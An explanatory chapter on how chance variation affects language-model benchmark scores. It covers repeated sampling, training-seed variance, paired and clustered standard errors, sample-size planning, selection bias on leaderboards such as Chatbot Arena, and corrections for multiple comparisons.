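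Repeated sampling is enough for a claim about a released model, because someone choosing a model doesn't care how other training runs would have turned out. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs. Suppose a team trains one model with an old method and one with a new method, tests each 50 times, and gets averages of 78% and 80%. The averages are precise, but the two-point gap may be a difference between these two models rather than between the methods. It would be better to train several models with each method and test each model once, because the spread of those scores includes variation from both training and sampling.

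### Testing the same model again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model 20 times on each of three mathematics tests: the 2024 AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier American competition) and MATH-500.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the spread. Its text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, while a caption says that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The largest of these figures cannot be standard deviations. If a model solves question i with probability pᵢ, and its answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score over repeated runs is

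√( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to the sum. The standard deviation is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each question, which gives 9.1 points for AIME's 30 questions. A figure of 15 points therefore makes sense only as the gap between the highest and lowest runs, which is typical for twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points.

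Later in the paper, Hochlehnert and colleagues list standard deviations for the same nine models, from separate runs with settings tuned for each model:

| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 40 | 500 |
| Largest possible standard deviation | 9.1 points | 7.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Measured standard deviation, lowest to highest model | 3.2–7.7 points | 2.7–5.7 points | 0.2–1.4 points |
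| Runs per model | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Open-RS2 was the most variable model on AIME, with an average score of 31.3%. Two randomly chosen runs would differ by almost nine points on average, so a single run is nearly useless for detecting a small gain.

Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by √K. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, averaging ten reduces it to 1.9 points, and averaging 30 reduces it to 1.1. The first version of the paper recommended at least ten runs on small tests, and the version published at the COLM conference raised this to 30. Among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, published AIME scores were based on anywhere from one run to 64. More runs do not make up for a small number of questions, however, because a thousand runs on AIME would still test only 30 problems.

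Scores for coding agents also vary between runs, though their tests are larger. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). The pass@1 a paper reported would differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run it used, equivalent to 11 to 30 tasks out of 500. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to take the most likely token every time. Small differences may grow as an agent works, because one changed command alters everything the agent sees afterwards.

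### Settings, machines and rounding

Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 shifted the average scores in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable scores. Changing top-p, a sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens, shifted scores by up to 8 points. The published AIME scores in their survey came from runs at temperatures between 0 and 0.7, so differences in sampling settings could account for part of a reported gain.

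They recommend giving each model its own best settings. This is fair if the models get equal tuning, but choosing settings by test score also selects for luck. Suppose temperature made no difference to scores, and a team tried 11 temperatures with ten runs at each. If single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of the 11 averages would be about 3 points too high. Tuning the settings on questions that aren't in the test avoids this.

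The researchers also ran the same models on five computing clusters. One of the smaller models varied by up to 8 points on AIME, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by up to 6. They then tried to remove the differences in three steps:

- With the same software package and the same type of graphics processor, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.3% on their own cluster and 11.3% on a rented one.
- After they turned on settings meant to make every calculation repeatable, OpenThinker2-7B averaged 53.0% on one type of processor and 57.1% on another.
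- With updated software and identical hardware, Bespoke-Stratos-7B still ranged from 19.3% to 23.0% in repeated runs on one cluster.

Rounding is a likely cause of the last result. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right and rounds after each step, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Processors do not always add in the same order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

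Like a new seed, this kind of rounding changes the answers without making the model better or worse on average, so differences between clusters are hard to interpret. If each cluster's score is the average of ten runs, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, five equally good clusters would typically be 4.4 points apart from best to worst. Across nine models, the largest such gap could easily reach 8 points by chance. The experiments show that fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same score, but they are weaker evidence that particular models do better on particular hardware.

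### Prompts, answer extraction and resource limits

Changes to the prompt or the grading can shift a score in one direction, and repeated runs will not average that out. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 3 70B scores 78.7% on MMLU when it picks a letter and 60.6% in the cloze format. Their own small models scored higher in the cloze format, so neither format is easier for every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did better on MATH-500 with meaningless filler text in the prompt than with instructions written for mathematics.

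Answer extraction can make a model appear to have lost skill. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, and its score on Greek mathematics problems fell from 92.9% to 83.3%. The fine-tuned model left out the requested final answer line on 18.2% of the problems, up from 3.3% before fine-tuning. Among responses that included the line, the score was 96.0% before fine-tuning and 95.8% after. Most of the loss may therefore be a failure to follow the format, though the model may also have skipped the line more often on harder problems.

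Agents' scores also depend on the computer the test runs on. If a program runs out of memory or time, the agent fails the task even if its approach was sound. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the most and least generous resource limits (p < 0.01), more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, memory and processing power for version 4.0. The method is to run the tasks with far more resources than they need, then choose limits that leave the scores unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but it also corrects some tasks and drops others, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

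### Training the model again

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting parameters. The table compares the variation between models with the standard error due to the limited number of questions. The scores are from the end of training, and the other two columns are averages over all of training.

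| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.41 points | 0.44 points |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.11 points | 2.03 points |
| MATH | 1.5% | 0.23 points | 0.14 points |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 25.9% | 0.57 points | 0.37 points |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5% | 0.22 points | 0.40 points |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compare one standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. For a fairer comparison, the table divides that margin by 1.96. The standard deviation between seeds is then about equal to the standard error on GSM8K and exceeds it on MATH and standard MMLU.

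These models could barely do mathematics and scored at about chance level on standard MMLU, so the absolute figures don't apply to models that score 80%. The experiment also didn't measure variation from the order of the data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) varied the data and the starting parameters in 1.3-billion-parameter models, using eight seeds, and found large differences in benchmark scores. Substantial differences remained when only the starting parameters changed.

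Fine-tuning can be much less predictable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing training data and recipes for their Greek model before repeating one recipe with new seeds. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions. The researchers estimated the sampling error of a test this size at ±3.4 points and the training variation at roughly twice that. Nearly all the differences they had tried to explain were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between these runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. In one later check, training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave 69.5%, and training on as many randomly chosen examples gave 69.0%.

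The "twice" is very uncertain because it depends on one bad run. The other two runs were only 0.2 points apart. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with three runs its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The weak run also omitted the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of its low score probably reflects format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say the pattern looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. This would still be a problem for anyone who trained only once and got the failed run.

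Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model learns from answers it samples itself, so random differences early in training can affect what it learns next. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), scores after reinforcement learning had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, according to the paper, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 training runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

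The variation can also be much smaller. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to do machine-learning work and compares a new method with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome. Three runs of the older method succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of the tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The new method averaged 20.8 points more, and each of its runs beat every run of the older method. Three seeds are more than enough to detect a gain of that size. However, all the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't measure variation from the earlier training stages.

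The variation also depends on the training method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) tested a method that adjusts an input image instead of training an adapter. On four benchmarks, including GSM8K, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.9 to 1.6 points for an ordinary adapter and 1.7 to 3.1 points for the new method. On a fifth benchmark, the new method's scores ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% across three runs. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new method is as stable as an old one.

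Testing a single trained model on many questions does not solve this problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two kinds of reward, three times each, and measured how strongly each model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. With one reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With the other, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. All six results were statistically significant within their own runs, but the first reward produced a negative effect in one run and positive effects in the other two. With only one run per reward, either reward could have appeared better.

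### Choosing benchmarks that can separate recipes

Developers often compare recipes on small models and use the winner to train a large one. This works only if the small models' scores differ by more than their random variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, devised a measure of how well a benchmark meets this condition:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with different recipes

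noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few checkpoints of one training run

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose models from several recipes score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%. Suppose also that the last checkpoints of one run (copies of the model saved during training) average 33%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is the range divided by the average (6/33), the noise is the standard deviation divided by the average (0.5/33), and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

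To test the measure, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, they calculated how many of the 300 possible pairs of collections ranked in the same order for small models as for models with 1 billion parameters. Random ordering would give about 50% agreement. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with this agreement (r = 0.79), while signal or noise alone did not.

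The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how often 150-million-parameter models predicted the larger models' order. It gives both figures for the usual score and for bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts the official answer.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Agreement, usual score | Agreement, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
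| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

For models this small, GSM8K and MATH scores were useless for choosing between recipes. The scores of 25 identical recipes would typically span about four standard deviations, so ratios of 1.2 and 1.9 are no evidence that the recipes differ. The ratios would be higher for models that can solve more of the problems.

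Bits per byte did much better, though the comparison slightly favors it because Heineman and colleagues define agreement with the same measure for both sizes of model. The 90% for MATH therefore describes how well small models' bits per byte predicted larger models' bits per byte, not how well it predicted the number of problems the larger models would solve.

A smaller test can work better for this purpose. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for their high ratios, had a higher combined ratio than the whole benchmark and predicted the larger models' order 2.6 percentage points more often. Heineman and colleagues suggest that the subjects with low ratios contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

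A high ratio does not rule out contamination. If one of the 25 text collections contained the test, the model trained on it would score higher, which would widen the gap between the best and worst models and make the benchmark's signal seem stronger.

### When retraining costs too much

Few teams can afford to train a large model ten times. They can instead repeat a few of their configurations and apply the result to the rest. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, compared 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, by training a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each. They retrained with new seeds for only five of the tokenizers and pooled the results:

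pooled variance = Σ (nᵢ − 1)·sᵢ² / Σ (nᵢ − 1)

Here nᵢ is the number of runs for configuration i and sᵢ is their standard deviation. Pooling makes the estimate much more reliable. With three runs of one configuration, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half the estimate to six times the estimate. With three runs of each of five configurations, the range narrows to roughly 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate. The method assumes that all configurations vary by about the same amount, which the ART results show is not always true.

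For 16 of the 24 languages in the tokenizer study's grammar test, variation between training seeds was smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Training variation was the main problem in the Greek fine-tuning project, however, so a team has to measure it for its own models and tests.

Researchers can also repeat the training with small models. This shows whether a method's advantage at that size holds across seeds, but the variation may differ in a larger model. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores rose during training. They take this as a sign that their estimates may also apply to longer training, but they did not repeat the experiment with larger models.

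Neighbouring checkpoints are the easiest substitute for repeated training runs because they already exist. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (r² of 0.82 and 0.86). Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also removes some of the noise. For the average of 30 benchmarks, this raised the agreement between small and larger models from 68.9% to 71.3%.

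*What Broke & Why* warns against using the variation between training steps to calculate how many seeds a claim needs. This is compatible with Heineman and colleagues' finding, because a correlation between step variation and seed variation shows which benchmarks are noisier but not that the two are equal in size. Checkpoints from one run share their starting parameters and most of their training, so chance can raise all their scores together. A team could measure the ratio of seed variation to checkpoint variation in small models and use it to estimate seed variation in a large model from its checkpoints, though this assumes that the ratio stays the same.

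A team can also vary other parts of the recipe along with the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trust one of their accuracy effects, a 6.9-point difference between two ways of organising the training, even though it is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their three seeds. They estimated it from 15 separately trained models, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0008).

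If none of this is possible, the claim should be narrower. A single training run can support the statement that a particular model scored 80%, but not that its training method adds two points. Three runs can support a slightly stronger claim. *DyJR* (2026) compares its reinforcement-learning method with two similar ones, using three runs of each, and reports an average score 1.5 points higher than one and 2.3 points higher than the other. It presents these as repeated-run comparisons, not significance tests, and warns that three runs give little information about how much results vary between training runs.

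## When is a small difference between two scores more than chance?

Repeated runs on the same questions show how much a model's score varies from run to run, but not how the model would have done on another, equally suitable set. Anyone judging a small gain has to allow for both sources of chance variation.

### Two kinds of noise

Miller separates the two. Let xᵢ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly. If the model answers each of n questions once, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is

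variance = ( Var(x) + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ) / n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a benchmark score into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard, so that the score depends on which questions the test contains. Prediction noise is large when the model often gives different answers to the same question. The two add up to p(1 − p)/n, the variance used to calculate the ordinary standard error, where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions.

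Averaging K answers to each question divides the second term of the variance, which comes from randomness in sampling answers, by K. If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can remove the second term entirely by recording the probability the model gives to the correct letter instead of sampling an answer.

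Setting the temperature to 0 also makes the answers nearly repeatable, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. With true-or-false questions, the model in the example would then always get a question right if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always get the others wrong. The second term would fall to zero, but the first would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total would be the same as with single sampled answers.

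### Comparing two models on the same questions

The comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k used the unpaired standard error, √( SE_A² + SE_B² ), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. It suits scores from two different sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones difficult, and this shared difficulty cancels out in a paired comparison:

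paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question.

Suppose model A solves 138 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and model B solves 144, a difference of 3.7 points:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 130 | 8 |
| A fails | 14 | 12 |

The unpaired standard error is 3.8 points. For the paired one, let a be the share of tasks that only A solves (8/164) and b the share that only B solves (14/164). The formula becomes

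√( (a + b − (b − a)²) / n )

and gives 2.8 points. The 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −1.9 to 9.2 points, so these results are compatible with no advantage at all.

There is also an exact test, which uses only the 22 tasks on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, would be 0.29. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, B would have to win by at least 17 to 5, a lead of 7.3 points.

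If the same pattern of results held on 5,000 questions, the paired standard error would be 0.5 points. The 3.7-point difference would then be about seven standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

Paired comparison is even more useful in combination with repeated answers. Wang gives these approximate figures for two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
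|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes much of the data noise, and averaging removes the prediction noise. In most of the benchmarks Wang studied, most of the noise left after pairing was prediction noise. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task. It rose to 3.5 standard errors when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

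Papers often publish only total scores, which are not enough for a paired test. But Wang found that, for two models with similar scores, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score, √(p(1 − p)/n). In the HumanEval example, this rule of thumb gives 2.7 points and the full calculation gives 2.8. The rule underestimates the paired error for multiple-choice scores close to random guessing.

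### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent of one another. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions concern just 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such tests:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the sum is positive and the error grows.

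For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages, clustering raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering made little difference.

Altered tests have the same problem when they contain many versions of each question. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small Qwen model on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from set to set. When they came from ten templates, with ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points. A standard approximation for this effect multiplies the standard error by

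√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 10 and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the factor is 2.8. The measured ratio was about 3.5, mainly because the sets of 100 templates used up a large share of those available, which made their scores unusually stable.

Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups. With ten templates, Qiu's 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the right value only 85% of the time. With SWE-bench Verified tasks from two software projects, coverage fell to 53%. To correct this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by the factor above. For pass@1 scores, the widened intervals contained the right value 93% to 98% of the time.

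### How many questions does it take?

Researchers can calculate in advance whether a test is large enough for the gain they hope to find. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference to be detected, ω² is the data noise that remains after pairing, σ² is each model's prediction noise, and K is the number of answers each model gives to each question. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ.

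In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no prediction noise. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 969 questions, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. The example contains a small error, because its assumed correlation of 0.5 would make ω² 1/12 and the requirement 727 questions. The assumption of no prediction noise matters much more. If each model gave one sampled answer per question, with the σ² of 1/6 from the earlier example, the requirement would rise from 969 to almost 3,900.

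When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable difference. With 198 questions and one answer to each, Miller calculates it as 13.2 points. Ten answers per question would reduce it to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

The next table applies this calculation to the standard benchmarks. It assumes that both models score about 80% and give one answer per question, that the questions are independent, and that Wang's rule holds for the paired error. It excludes variation between training runs.

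| Benchmark | Smallest observed difference that is significant, paired | Minimum detectable difference, paired | Minimum detectable difference, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| MATH (full test) | 1.1 points | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| MATH-500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| HumanEval | 6.1 points | 8.7 points | 12.4 points |

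For scores near 50%, these figures should be a quarter larger. For scores near 95%, they should be a little over half as large.

A rise from 78% to 80% on GSM8K falls just short of statistical significance, even in a paired comparison. If the true gain were two points, a single test would give a significant result only about 44% of the time. An observed gain must exceed about 2.2 points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gain. If researchers publish mainly significant results from small tests, the reported gains will be too large, even when every experiment is honest.

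### Very small tests

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, assumes that scores would follow a bell curve if the model took many similar tests. This is a good approximation with thousands of questions but not with a few dozen. If a model solves 28 of a year's 30 AIME problems, the formula gives an interval from 84% to 102%. If it solves all 30, the interval has no width, even though the model could still fail on other problems like these.

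Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests of models whose true ability they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Resampling the questions (the bootstrap) did not solve the problem. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

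with z = 1.96. For 28 correct answers out of 30 it runs from 79% to 98%, and for 30 out of 30 from 89% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the results. For a score of 30 out of 30, the interval is 89% to 99.9%. They extend the method to paired comparisons and to grouped questions, where it was the only method they tried that stayed accurate on small tests.

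Miller and Wang both use the bell-curve approximation, and Wang considers it adequate above about 100 questions. Its error rate for a single score in the middle of the range is 7.5% instead of 5%, which is a mild failure. But the better methods take no extra effort, and the choice of method can matter in a comparison. In the HumanEval example, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.20, while the exact test gives 0.29.

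A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability that one model is better, which a p-value does not. If we start by assuming that B's true share of the disagreements is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the 14-to-8 split gives B about a 90% chance of being better. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.29, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. The result justifies picking B if a team must choose now, but it is too weak to publish as an established improvement.

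### What the usual error leaves out

The choice of prompt, marking program and judge adds uncertainty that more questions don't remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much each contributes by testing several combinations. In two applications where language models judged text, one for safety and one for political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large.

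In the safety application, three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were acceptable. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and differences in how they treated particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Adding a second judge would therefore have reduced the error much more than adding a second prompt would have.

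More data can make confidence intervals less reliable for a team that uses only one judge and one prompt. Messing used language models to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals were reasonably accurate. With 2,000, they contained the average verdict across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's verdicts.

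These findings apply much less to tests with fixed answers. On MMLU, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the choice among four prompts for 2.7%. But Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies to it were cut off. Including that prompt and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. The usual error estimate for MMLU is roughly right as long as the prompts produce answers that can be scored.

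Some leaderboards report intervals that are too narrow because they count only the variation between repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, published intervals of this kind, and they showed a clear difference in four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and of agent software, overlapped for all 16 pairs. Someone who will only ever use one agent program doesn't need the allowance for software, but almost everyone needs the allowance for tasks.

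### The best of many

Reporting only the best result inflates the score more as the number of attempts grows. If 20 variants of a model are equally good and their measured scores vary independently, the best score will on average be 1.9 standard errors above the true value, compared with 1.5 for 10 variants and 2.2 for 50. At a score of 80% on GSM8K, the best of 20 would be about 2.1 points too high on average.

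The best variant's advantage over the average is smaller when all the variants answer the same questions, since an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If Wang's rule holds for them, the variants share half of their variance, and the best of 20 will beat the average by about 1.5 points, which is still most of a two-point gain.

Real variants are rarely all equally good, so the highest score usually reflects some ability as well as luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever scores best. When the candidates take a fresh test, the best one's measured gain overstates its true gain on average by

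(1 − h²) · s · κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the multiplier above, which is 1.9 for 20 candidates. If s is 2 points and h² is 0.5, the candidate with the largest measured gain will look 3.7 points better than the average one, and about half of that lead will be luck.

Accepting any change that appears to help has a similar effect. Suppose a change lowers a model's true score by one point, and the measurement has a standard error of one point. The change will still appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to raise the score by half a point on average.

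The solution is to test the chosen variant again and report only the second result. If the second test uses the same questions, it removes the luck in the first answers, but the variant may still score well because it happens to suit those questions. A second test on new questions removes both kinds of luck.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On this scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%.

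In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and could publish the score of just one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google over three months. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

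The size of this inflation is disputed. The paper's simulation helps little, partly because the paper's summary describes a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text describes about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread of scores. The criticism is fair because the gain depends almost entirely on that spread. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

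Messing's results explain much of the disagreement. With a median of only 163 votes per model, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add 45 points. With 3,464 votes, the median at launch on the live leaderboard, it would add about 10, which is close to LMArena's figure. Luck in selection therefore probably added about ten points to the score of a model with the usual number of votes, which can still change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

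Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. LMArena is right, since the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, but Singh and colleagues are also right that a company that could publish the higher score would have gained from the noise.

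LMArena also argues that private testing is useful because it helps companies find their best model. Selecting the model with the highest score does improve what gets released, but it also overstates that model's score. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address companies choosing the best of many scores and leaving the rest unpublished.

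LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 lets any company test several variants of a model. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Selection does not bias the new votes, but some bias remains in the score if the earlier votes still count. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point overstatement to about 7 points.

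A second complaint was that the largest companies received far more of the Arena's prompts and votes than others did. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. It does show that training aimed at a benchmark raises scores on prompts of this kind. Collecting more votes wouldn't remove such an advantage, because it isn't caused by chance.

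### Many comparisons at once

Comparing two equally good methods on 20 independent benchmarks has a 64% chance of producing at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. Researchers can correct for this by using a stricter significance threshold when they make more comparisons.

Holm's method is a common way to correct for multiple comparisons. It orders the p-values of m comparisons from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one fails. That comparison and all later ones count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a first search through many ideas.

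Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to the 36 pairs formed by nine models, using MMLU scores from a table in Meta's Llama 3 report. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three would have been significant at the 5% level without the correction.

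Chandrahas had only the total scores and so used an unpaired test, which probably hid real differences. If Wang's rule holds, each of these gaps would be about 1.4 times as many standard errors in a paired test, and all three would be significant after the correction. The example is a stronger reason to publish results for each question than to doubt the order of those nine models.

Readers can't correct for comparisons that the researchers don't report. If the researchers tried 50 versions of a method and describe only one, a reader who corrects for one comparison will be far too lenient. The same problem arises when a team has consulted a development suite hundreds of times.

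Several weak results can also add up to a strong one. Wang suggests dividing the gain on each benchmark by its standard error, which gives a value z, and combining these as

z_combined = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Gains of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 standard errors on three benchmarks give a combined value of 2.3, which is significant even though none of the gains is significant alone. The calculation assumes that the team chose the benchmarks in advance and that the errors in the scores are independent, which they aren't if all three scores come from one lucky training run.

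### Significant, important and equal

With enough questions or answers, any real difference, however small, becomes statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and another has a 61% chance. Enough repeated answers would show that the second model is better. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most frequent answer, both would score 100%.

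Whether a gain matters depends on its cost and use. An extra point on MMLU may justify a free change to the training data but not a doubling of the computing budget. Researchers can decide beforehand how large a gain they need, then compare it with the confidence interval. If they need at least two points and the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.1, the gain is real but too small. If it runs from −1 to 5, they need a larger test to tell whether the gain is large enough.

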